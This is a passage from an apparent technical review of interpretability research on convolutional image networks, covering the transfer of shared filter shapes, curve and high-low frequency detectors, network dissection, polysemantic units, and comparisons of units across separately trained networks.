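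The shuffling result shows that the filters are general, but it is also evidence against reading each one as a detector. What a depthwise filter responds to depends on the channel it slides over. On a channel that carries brightness, the −1, 0, 1 filter responds where dark meets bright. On a channel that is active wherever there is fur, the same filter responds along the left edge of a furry region. If a deep filter were a detector for dogs' ears, moving it to a random layer should ruin it. Since the network does nearly as well after the shuffle, a deep unit's response to ears must come largely from the channels that feed it.

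Babaiee and colleagues also ran a test that transferred the channel mixing along with the filters. They used ResNet-50, an older design whose 3 by 3 convolutions combine positions and channels together. They copied all 49 of its convolutional layers from a network trained on man-made objects, froze them, and trained only the linear readout on natural classes. The network kept 92.5% of its accuracy on those classes, so a score of 80% would fall to 74%. This shows that the copied layers represent images in a way that lets one linear layer separate many animals and plants, but it isn't evidence about filter shapes.

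The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less of their accuracy, about as much as the 2014 network did. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialisation were inherent in deep layers, the deeper and more accurate networks should show more of it, not less. The width of the last representation may also matter. It has 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50 and 512 in ResNet-18, so the readout in ResNet-50 has more inputs to use even if the individual units are equally specialised.

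They also reversed the procedure on ResNet-18, freezing the later layers and retraining the earlier ones. By the 2014 reasoning, the result would imply that later layers are general and early layers specialised, which contradicts the accepted view. This suggests that accuracy lost in a transfer is not a reliable measure of specialisation.

### Transfers between small datasets

To test whether the filters depend on the type of picture, Babaiee and colleagues trained a small network, ConvNeXt Femto, separately on six collections: food photographs, hand-drawn sketches, CIFAR-10, the similar STL-10, cat and dog breeds, and flowers. They then transferred depthwise filters between every pair of networks, and from a network trained on ImageNet to each of them. The baseline for each collection was a network retrained with frozen filters from the earlier run on that collection, so that every network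 compared started with trained filters.

On the pets, this baseline reached 52.4%. Filters from ImageNet raised it by 3.6 percentage points, while those from the food photographs raised it by 9.5 and those from the sketches by 11.5. A drawing of a teapot has little in common with a photograph of a spaniel, so this is good evidence that useful filter shapes don't depend on subject matter. Filters also transferred between architectures. Those from a HorNet trained on food raised the pets score by 3.1 points, even though HorNet's blocks are quite different.

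Filters from larger collections generally improved accuracy on smaller ones, but transfers in the other direction mostly lowered it. Filters from the flower dataset, which has only about 2,000 training images, lowered accuracy on food by 8.2 points, and filters from the pet dataset lowered it by 9.1. These results fit the idea that networks approach a good set of shapes as they see more images. They don't fit the stronger claim that networks converge to that set regardless of the dataset, because then the flower network's filters would have worked as well for food as any others.

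Babaiee and colleagues then transferred the mixing weights instead and let the network learn the filters. On the food dataset, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6% even when the mixing weights came from the network's own earlier run. They describe such losses as universal, but their tables show one exception, the pets dataset, where accuracy rose from 36.3% to 43.6%. The losses don't prove that the mixing is specialised, because specialisation for a different task can't explain the drop on food, where the weights came from the same task. Co-adaptation between the filters and the mixing weights is a more likely cause, so this test doesn't show where class-specific knowledge lies.

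### The search for eight filters

If a few shapes recur, it should be possible to list them. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this for 7 by 7 depthwise filters in the following steps.

1. They collected the depthwise filters from every layer of a range of publicly available trained networks. From each filter they subtracted its mean, and then scaled it to length 1.
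2. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each filter of 49 numbers to a single number between 0 and 1.
3. They took 50 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and ran the reconstructing half on each, which produced 50 candidate shapes.
4. They replaced every filter $f$ in a trained network with the nearest version of a candidate $f'$, where a version is any filter of the form $af' + b$. The number $a$ stretches or inverts the shape, and $b$ adds the same constant to all 49 weights.
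5. They removed candidates one at a time from ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, always dropping the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left.
6. They sampled four new candidates around each of the best ten and repeated the removal, which ended with eight shapes.

In the step 4 fit, when the candidate has mean 0 and length 1, the best $a$ is the sum of the products of the two filters' corresponding weights, and the best $b$ is the mean of the trained filter's weights. For example, if the trained filter has only three weights, 1, 2, 4, and the candidate is −0.71, 0, 0.71, then $a = 2.12$ and $b = 2.33$. The replacement filter is 0.83, 2.33, 3.83, which keeps the upward slope but loses the slight bend.

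Each filter keeps its own $a$ and $b$, so a network with "eight filters" has eight shapes but still thousands of distinct filters. In ConvNeXt V2 Huge, the largest network tested, the replacement reduces the roughly 2.4 million weights in 49,632 filters to about 99,000 values of $a$ and $b$, plus a choice of shape for each filter. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet after the replacement, without retraining.

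| Network | Filters | Original | 50 candidates | 8 selected | 8 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 0.10 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 0.09 |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 78.1 | 1.0 |

A fall from 86.3% to 82.8% is small for such a drastic change, particularly as the other weights stayed fixed. The HorNet result is even stronger evidence of recurrence, because Babaiee and colleagues selected the shapes for their effect on a different network, ConvNeXt. However, all these networks learned from ImageNet.

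The random filters are a weaker control than their near-zero scores suggest. A random shape of 49 weights typically has a correlation of only about 0.14 with any given filter, and the best of eight would reach perhaps 0.25. The fitted replacement then captures about 6% of the variation in the original filter, so the control nearly flattens every filter, which unsurprisingly destroys the network. Ten evenly spaced candidates from the autoencoder were all plausible filter shapes, but they did almost as badly in ConvNeXt V2 Huge, scoring 2.0%.

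Babaiee and colleagues also trained networks from the start with the eight shapes frozen and only a bias to adjust them. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training, while HorNet Tiny did half a point worse than with ordinary training. On the pets, ConvNeXt Femto rose from 36.3% to 66.4%, higher than with filters transferred from ImageNet. Supplying the filters probably helped so much there because the collection has fewer than 4,000 images, too few to learn good filters from.

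### What the eight shapes are

Two of the eight filters detect edges, one vertical and one horizontal. The middle row of the vertical-edge filter is 0.20, 0.20, 0.54, −0.03, −0.53, −0.20, −0.22, so it is a smoother version of the −1, 0, 1 filter with the signs reversed. Four more take the difference between the centre pixel and a neighbour above, below, left or right of it. The remaining two have most of their weight on the centre pixel. One has 0.98 there and slightly negative weights around it, which sharpens the image. The other has 0.92 there and about 0.15 on the four nearest neighbours, which blurs the image a little.

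Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, compared these shapes with scale-space theory, a branch of image processing that derives filters from principles instead of data. One principle is that smoothing an image must not create new structure. The theory arrives at Gaussian blurs and their derivatives, and Lindeberg and colleagues wrote an idealised formula of this kind for each of the eight shapes. They then trained several versions of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, three times each. Average accuracy was 82.8% with ordinary learned filters, 82.7% with the eight extracted shapes and 82.5% with the idealised ones.

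Lindeberg and colleagues decided which shape went where in these networks by matching the filters of a fully trained network, and they started the other weights from a pretrained one. The experiment therefore shows that eight formulas are enough if one already knows where to use each one.

In the same matching, 4,176 of the trained network's 6,624 spatial filters were nearest to the blur and 915 to the sharpening filter. About three quarters of the filters are therefore closest to a shape that passes its channel on with modest changes. This may partly explain why shuffling does so little harm, since most swaps would exchange one such filter for another. It also makes the recurrence less impressive than the phrase "eight universal filters" suggests, because two networks could agree on most of their filters simply by having many that barely alter their input.

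When Lindeberg and colleagues put their idealised shapes into a trained network without retraining, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for the extracted shapes in the same test. After training, the difference almost disappeared. The other weights can evidently compensate for filters that are somewhat wrong, so good accuracy after training is weak evidence that a network needs one exact set of shapes.

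### Networks with random filters

Other experiments show how far this compensation can go. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze the spatial filters of various networks at their random initial values and trained the rest. On ImageNet, the networks lost only 3.2 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy, except for ResNet-18, which lost 35.3.

The difference between them is a mixing step. In the networks that did well, a layer that only mixes channels follows the spatial filters, and ResNet-18 has no such layer. If several filters $K_j$ slide over the same channel $X$ and the next layer adds up their outputs, then

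$$\sum_j w_j\,(K_j * X) = \Big(\sum_j w_j K_j\Big) * X$$

so mixing the outputs is equivalent to applying one filter that is itself a mixture. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, and nine random filters almost always suffice to build any other 3 by 3 filter as a weighted sum. The network can therefore learn an edge filter without changing a single spatial weight. Real networks depart from this ideal because they often apply a rectifier or some other operation between the two steps.

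Gavrikov and Keuper tested the explanation by adding mixing steps to a variant of ResNet-18. With frozen random filters and no added mixing, the network reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding one mixing step after each spatial layer raised this to 61.3%, and also using 64 times as many random filters raised it to 72.5%, almost the same as the ordinary trained network's 72.6%. Yosinski and colleagues probably got near-chance results from random layers for a similar reason, since freezing an ordinary convolutional layer also freezes its mixing.

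*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey, 2025) tested training each part alone. Networks that learned only the channel mixing and kept random spatial filters came close to fully trained ones on ImageNet, while networks that learned only the spatial filters did far worse. This is partly because the mixing has many more weights. Still, if random filters do nearly as well as learned ones, it is hard to argue that learned filter shapes hold most of what a network learns.

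Some evidence suggests that filter shapes do matter. When Cazenavette and colleagues used the same nine random filters for every channel, accuracy dropped sharply, whereas ConvNeXt networks do well with the same eight selected shapes throughout. The networks differ in design, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the choice of shapes matters when there are only a few. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that random filters fall further behind learned ones as filters grow from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, unless the network has many more of them to mix. Large learned filters vary mostly near the centre and stay almost constant towards the edges, and mixtures of random filters don't reproduce this pattern.

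The eight shapes have the same concentration around the centre, so their advantage over random filters might come more from their compactness than their exact form. One could test this by training ConvNeXt from scratch with eight frozen random filters, and again with eight confined to the central pixels. Babaiee and colleagues report neither experiment; they tried random filters only in already trained networks.

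### Shared structure in the weights of many networks

The evidence so far comes from a few designs. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) examined a much broader sample of 1,464,797,156 filters, all 3 by 3, from 647 publicly available networks. The networks were trained on 71 datasets, including medical scans and astronomical images, and performed 11 kinds of task. The sample is still lopsided, because 355 of the networks were ImageNet classifiers.

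They scaled each filter by its largest weight, found the principal patterns that make up the whole collection, and described every filter by how much of each pattern it contains. Two networks count as similar if these amounts have similar distributions, whether or not individual filters match. Retraining a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 from different random weights produced almost identical distributions, while those of MobileNetV2 varied more from run to run. Distributions were also fairly similar across tasks and types of image. The main exceptions were discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones.

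Much of the variation that Gavrikov and Keuper found came from what they call degenerate filters, which are close to zero, nearly identical to one another, or no different from random numbers. In an average layer, 12% of the filters were close to zero, and in about a tenth of the layers more than half were. Two networks may therefore look different because one is too large for its task and has many filters that do nothing, even if the working filters have the same shapes. Networks may also look more alike than their working filters are, because filters that do nothing are alike in every network. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that classification networks differ from each other in their first layers as well as their deeper ones, so the case for recurring features is not completely settled even in the first layer.

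*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, December 2025) makes a broader claim about weights. It analysed more than 1,100 networks and found that a few principal directions account for most of the variation in their weights, across different tasks. But most of these networks were transformers, and 500 were adapters, small sets of additional weights trained on top of the same language model. Networks with a common starting point are likely to resemble each other, so the adapters are not evidence that networks trained from different random weights would share the same principal directions.

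Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, studied both spatial filters and channel mixing. They trained versions of VGG-11, a plain network with eight convolutional layers, and computed the principal patterns of the spatial filters in each layer. The same set of patterns appeared in every layer from the second on, whether the filters were 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7, and whether the network was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. With random labels, the patterns were slightly distorted.

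The arrangement of channels is arbitrary, so they aligned the networks before comparing the mixing. They ran the same images through two networks, found the rotation that best maps one network's representation at a layer onto the other's, and applied it to the weights of the next layer. The test therefore does not distinguish between a unit and a direction. They then scored how well the principal directions of the two sets of mixing weights agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected after a random rotation and 1 is the agreement expected from two samples of the same distribution. They used networks with fixed spatial filters for these comparisons, so that only the mixing could differ.

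Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar mixing weights over a range of layers, though the similarity faded towards the readout. Part of the mixing therefore recurs too, and isn't specific to the training classes. Two networks trained on different random labels also resembled each other up to about the fifth layer, but the similarity score between a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels was only about 0.2. A network that has memorised random labels has nearly the same principal filter patterns as one trained on true labels, but Guth and Ménard could distinguish the two by how each combines channels.

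## Features as single units that detect something

How a layer combines its input channels determines what each of its units responds to. Many researchers use "feature" to mean such a unit. In this sense, a feature recurs if a second network has a unit that detects the same thing. Checking this requires knowing what the unit in the first network detects, which is hard to establish. The most thorough attempt concerns ten units in InceptionV1 that appear to detect curves.

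### Seven tests of a curve detector

The ten units are in mixed3b, an early layer. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues find them interesting because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears and faces, for example, which many researchers doubt. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that the units detect curves, and each guards against a different mistake.

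The easiest test is to collect the ImageNet photographs that make a unit fire. Photographs that strongly excite a curve unit reliably contain a curve at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted curves. The unit is therefore unlikely to respond mostly to something unrelated to curves, but it could still respond to something that usually appears with them. Many of the photographs that most excite unit 379, which the OpenAI group studied most closely, show clocks, and a clock detector would have produced much the same collection.

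Feature visualisation addresses this problem. It searches for the image that maximises the activation $a_k$ of unit $k$,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a_k(x),$$

over all possible images instead of a fixed collection of photographs. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, so a clock would appear only if it helped to excite the unit. For the curve units, the result is a plain curve. Researchers can also generate several images at once and reward them for differing from each other. These images still all showed curves, which makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely.

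The group also drew curves by computer so that they could vary one property at a time. Simple drawings raised the units' activation up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference, so the units don't depend on a particular material or object with round edges. The group then drew angles to test whether the units respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. An angle excited a unit somewhat when one of its arms lined up with the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. Straight edges also produced a partial response, which makes sense if a straight edge is treated as a curve with an infinite radius. However, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations.

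A fourth test checks that the ten units detect the same feature at different angles. When the group rotated a photograph that excited one unit, that unit's activation rose and fell smoothly, and as it fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. A unit that responded to roundness in general would have stayed active throughout. Together the ten units span the full circle, with some gaps. Other units that respond to two orientations help fill these gaps, as do additional curve detectors that researchers later found with sparse autoencoders.

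In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested a prediction based on this idea. They trained a network designed so that half of its units formed sets of 16 rotated copies. It too developed curve detectors, along with similar sets of units for object boundaries and parted fur. The network classified images very badly, and the researchers matched the units by eye, but the curve detectors could easily have failed to appear.

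No set of test images can include everything, so a unit might respond to something nobody thought to try. The fifth test therefore examines the weights that connect earlier line and curve detectors to the unit. Along the path of the curve, the weights from an early curve detector of the same orientation are positive, and those from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative, so the unit adds up evidence that each short piece bends the right way. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything else activates the unit, although they don't understand the role of many small weights.

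The sixth test is to check which later units take input from the curve units. Those later units detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if the curve units detect curves. If later layers had mostly used the curve units to recognise fur, "curve detector" would describe what excites the units but not how the network uses them.

As a last test, the group set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand to check whether their explanation of the weights left out anything essential. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small program that filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of units over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the resulting units with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade units handle colour and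 texture less well, so the explanation covers drawings better than photographs.

### Ordinary photographs

Olah and colleagues accept that the seven tests together don't exclude a rare second trigger. An activation of 24 standard deviations is also far outside the normal range, so a unit could detect curves when it fires that strongly but respond to all sorts of things when it fires more weakly, as it does most of the time.

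Unit 379 fires on about 11% of image patches, and the number of patches falls exponentially as the activation rises. Nick Cammarata, one of the group, sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into four categories: a curve at the unit's orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve more than 45 degrees away. The categories separated cleanly by activation. Curves at the unit's orientation produced the highest activations, and curves more than 45 degrees away produced the most negative values, before the rectifier set them to zero.

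Weak activations are so common that they could still matter more in total, so the group weighted each activation by how often it occurs. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. The other 45% came from patches in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve. When the group visualised what had activated the unit in such patches, they found that many contained faint curves he had missed. It is plausible that he missed them, particularly as he had begun to see afterimages of curves after looking at hundreds of them. But this uses visualisations derived from the unit to correct labels that were supposed to be an independent check on it.

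The labels also suggest that most patches with curves excite the unit weakly or not at all. Out of 100,000 patches, 89,000 would be silent. If 2% of those contained a curve, the unit would miss 1,780 curves, which could easily outnumber the strong responses. Some of these misses are probably labelling errors, which would dominate any estimate of the share of curves the unit detects, so the group didn't calculate one. We therefore have good evidence that a strong response from unit 379 means a curve, but we don't know what share of curves produce one.

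### A detector that nobody expected

*Zoom In* describes high-low frequency detectors, which researchers could explain even though they had not expected to find them. Each of these units fires when one side of its field of view has a fine, busy pattern and the other side is smooth or blurred. Mixed3a, the layer before the curve units, has fifteen of them, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines them in detail. If researchers could explain only the units they expected, such as curve detectors, they might just be fitting familiar names to whatever they saw.

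In photographs, one of these units fires at changes in texture that aren't necessarily the edges of objects, such as the text of a watermark or the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. It also fires for a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background and for the lattice of a microphone, which on their own would suggest that it detects the edge of an object in focus.

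The researchers then drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, and varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. Every high-low frequency detector receives input from the same two groups of units in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The detectors' weights differ in the side on which each group excites or inhibits the unit.

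The next layer uses the high-low frequency detectors largely to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of these later units respond whichever side has the fine pattern, since a change in either direction is evidence of a boundary. So researchers can understand at least one kind of unit they hadn't anticipated, though a change in spatial frequency is still a simple property to draw and measure.

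### The dog-head unit

It is harder to tell what units in higher layers detect. Unit 409 in mixed4b fires for photographs of dogs' heads, but Olah points out that it might instead be a snout detector with a wide field of view, or respond to a kind of fur that only grows on heads. The image optimised to activate the unit contains snouts, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they would be on a head, though the geometry is impossible. This arrangement is evidence against both alternatives, since eyes wouldn't help activate a detector for only snouts or fur.

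Several of the other tests take more work for a dog-head detector than for a curve detector. A plain curve varies mainly in orientation and radius, so a grid of drawn examples can cover nearly every case, but a dog's head varies in breed, pose, expression, lighting and much else. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering heads from different angles with a three-dimensional model, but a model of a spaniel wouldn't show how the unit responds to a greyhound. Near misses are also harder to choose. Lines and angles are the natural ones for a curve, while those for a dog's head might be wolves, teddy bears or a dog's face printed on a cushion, and people could disagree about which of these the detector should accept.

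Tests based on weights remain easy to apply. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. Over three layers, the two pathways inhibit each other, and later units combine them to respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. The researchers could easily have got this prediction wrong if they had misread the unit.

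But interpreting a unit's weights requires knowing what the units below it detect. The curve units are only a few layers from the pixels, and the group traced them back to the pixels. A dog-head unit depends on supposed detectors for snouts and ears, which depend on other units in turn. If someone mistakes a unit that detects patches of wet black texture for a nose detector, every account of a head that includes it will be slightly wrong. The best check would have been to build a dog-head detector by hand, which nobody in the group did.

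### Network dissection

Spending months on ten units is impractical when a network has thousands. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of units. It used 63,305 images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly down to the individual pixel. The procedure treats each unit as if it were meant to mark the area of an image that shows one of these concepts.

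1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold, $M_k$.
4. For each concept $c$, compare this with the area that people labelled, $L_c$, over the relevant images:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

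5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

The score is the overlap divided by the total area that either mask covers. If a unit marks 50,000 pixels, lamps occupy 60,000, and 10,000 are in both, the score is 10,000/100,000 = 0.1. The threshold of 0.04 is low. When the two areas are equal, a unit passes if just 8% of the area it marks belongs to the concept. One reason for the low threshold is that a unit marks only its top 0.5% of positions. If a concept fills 5% of the pixels, even a unit that marks nothing else can't score above 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

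In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, 81 of the 256 units qualified as object detectors, for 40 different objects. The training labels were places such as "kitchen" and "coast", so the network had never received labels for most of these objects. To check the units' names, the researchers showed people the 15 image patches that activated each unit of a similar AlexNet most strongly and asked whether a name described most of them. The table covers the units for which people had agreed on a description, and gives the share of human and automatic names that the raters accepted.

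| Layer | Units with an agreed description | Human names accepted | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic names work best in the highest layer, where people accepted the names of about 138 of the 256 units. The result is poor for the first layer, even though its units are easily recognised edge and colour filters. This is mostly because the list of concepts has eleven colours and 47 textures but no entry for an edge at 30 degrees. For the same reason, the procedure labels one unit in InceptionV1 "cat" although it appears to detect whiskers that point left.

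A unit's name can also obscure what the unit responds to. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on places. A unit that had detected white dogs gradually became a waterfall detector. Of the 117 units whose names changed, 96 kept a similar shape, texture or colour, while only 13 kept a similar type of object. The white-dog unit may have been detecting something white and streaky all along, or it may have started as a real dog detector and changed in small steps.

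### Are units better than random directions?

Naming units only makes sense if individual units are special. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they aren't. They took a layer's representation $\phi(x)$, chose a random direction $v$, and looked for the test images with the largest $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$, a weighted sum of all the units' activations. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared a property such as a rounded upper stroke. The same happened with photographs in AlexNet. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

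Network dissection made it possible to measure whether single units are more meaningful than typical directions. Bau and colleagues multiplied the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, and ran the procedure again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller losses. If typical directions were as meaningful as units, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

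The rotation doesn't destroy any information, because the next layer can undo it, as with the red cubes and blue eggs earlier. To check that a network can learn from the rotated version, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so measuring accuracy would not have shown whether a layer had many nameable units or few.

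The two results disagree because the tests use different amounts of data. Szegedy and colleagues judged each direction by the handful of images that activated it most. In the rotated layer, Zhou and colleagues found a direction for heads whose top images looked highly consistent, but its overlap score over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. A few striking images therefore appear to be weak evidence about either a direction or a unit. The rotated directions might still respond to properties that the dataset has no word for, but it would be a strange coincidence if only the properties with English names lined up with single units in the original layer.

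This alignment isn't guaranteed, however. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it helps a network rotate its representation as it learns. If they are right, two equally accurate networks could contain much the same information while only one has units that detect something people can name.

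### Disagreement between measures

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied dissection to VGG-16, a deeper network that they had trained on the 365 kinds of place. Unit 150 seemed to detect aeroplanes, with an overlap score of 0.09, although aeroplanes were not among the training labels, which included related places such as "runway" and "hangar". The researchers then used the unit to pick out the two aeroplane classes in ImageNet, by checking whether its highest activation in a photograph exceeded a threshold. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on aeroplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%.

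Suppose the unit is right 85.6% of the time both on photographs with aeroplanes and on those without. Among 100,000 ImageNet photographs, about 200 would show aeroplanes, and the unit would fire for 171 of them. It would also fire for some 14,400 other photographs, so only about one in 85 of its detections would be an aeroplane. Whether unit 150 detects aeroplanes therefore depends on whether one cares more about the aeroplanes it finds or its false alarms.

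*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) takes up this problem. Earlier researchers had reported many highly selective units but measured selectivity in different ways, and they disagreed about how much such units contribute to recognising objects. The paper therefore compares a range of measures, mainly on AlexNet. One of them takes a unit's mean activation on its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, and its mean on all other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$, and computes

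$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A unit whose mean activation is 1 for the class it responds to most and 0.1 for other classes scores 0.82, close to the maximum of 1. But it would get the same score if it output 10 for a tenth of the images in its top class and 0 for the rest of that class, and it would then miss 90% of the objects it supposedly detects. A claim that two networks both have a "dog detector" is therefore hard to evaluate without both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

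One reply is that a network can rely on a unit even if the unit isn't a good classifier by itself. Bau and colleagues tested this by setting units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero. The four units whose removal most harmed the network's ability to recognize ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing these four lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed. When the researchers instead kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

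The pattern was similar for the other classes, so the network depends on small groups of units. This is good evidence that the network uses these units, but weaker evidence that their names are accurate. The researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, and removing a unit that detects white, uneven texture would presumably harm the recognition of ski resorts just as much as removing a true snow detector.

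### When optimised images mislead

Feature visualisation is supposed to settle such questions by separating what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies it, but it can also mislead. In feature visualisations, unit 406 in mixed4a, one layer above the curve units, looks like a detector for upward curves that also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it fires for the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Here the photographs corrected the artificial images, the reverse of what happened with the clocks.

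*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a more serious problem in the fully connected layers near the end of a network, where many units respond to several kinds of photograph. The researchers optimised an image to excite one such unit and got a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. They often got the same hybrid even when they started from averages of different groups of photographs that excite the unit. Someone who saw only this image might think the unit detects dogs in baths, when it may respond to a dog or a bathtub alone.

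More generally, an optimised image shows that some combination of patterns is enough to excite a unit, but not that the unit needs all of them. It also looks very unlike a photograph, so it may excite the unit through different weights than ordinary images do. Researchers can address both problems by checking the image against photographs and the unit's weights, as the OpenAI group did for curves. This is feasible for a few units, but a survey that names thousands of them from their optimised images alone will misname some.

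### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units fail the tests because they don't detect any single thing. The best known of these polysemantic units is the cat-and-car unit mentioned earlier, number 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e. Its optimised images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny front of a car. Because these are distinct things, Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the unit responds to some subtle property they share, such as a pair of round shapes side by side.

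Polysemantic units, which have several meanings, make weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and it is unclear which ones the network uses. Olah and colleagues think polysemantic units arise from superposition, in which a network uses fewer units by spreading a feature across several that already detect other things.

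It is not clear how common they are. In 2020 Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of the units in the early layers. The rest may be polysemantic, or the group may not have worked out what they do. But the units that researchers understand are concentrated near the input, so they may not be representative of the whole network.

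Network dissection tends to hide the problem because it gives each unit only its best-matching name. If a unit divides its marked area equally between three unrelated things and fully covers one of them, its score for that one is 1/3, more than eight times the threshold, and the count would include it as an ordinary detector. Bau and colleagues dissected a GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) in which one unit responded to both white ellipsoids and jets.

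Polysemantic units also make it unclear what it means for a unit to recur. A second network might have one unit that responds to cat faces and teapots, and another that responds to car fronts and mushrooms. Neither would be a counterpart of unit 55, so a unit-by-unit comparison would probably show no match, even though both networks detect cat faces and car fronts.

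## Whether the same units appear in separately trained networks

A unit that detects one simple thing is easier to look for in a second network than one that responds to a mix of things, like unit 55. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully. They show examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a residual network (one in which some connections skip over layers). High-low frequency detectors appear in the same four networks. These networks differ considerably in depth and layout, so the detectors aren't a by-product of InceptionV1's design. They also found such detectors in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

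They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet put much work into comparing networks. Someone who looks for curve detectors in a new network and finds ten has learned nothing about the other units in the layer. They wanted researchers to characterise several features and then show rigorously that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. To show that circuits recur too, researchers would have to find matching features across several layers of each model and check that the weights between them have the same structure.

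Most large studies compare every unit in one network with every unit in another without first establishing what any of the units detects.

### Pairing the units of two networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made the first systematic comparison of units across separately trained networks. They trained four networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was an AlexNet without the split between two processors, so that any grouping of units would arise from training. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy.

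They then ran the ImageNet validation photographs through two of the networks and correlated every unit in a layer of the first with every unit in the same layer of the second:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

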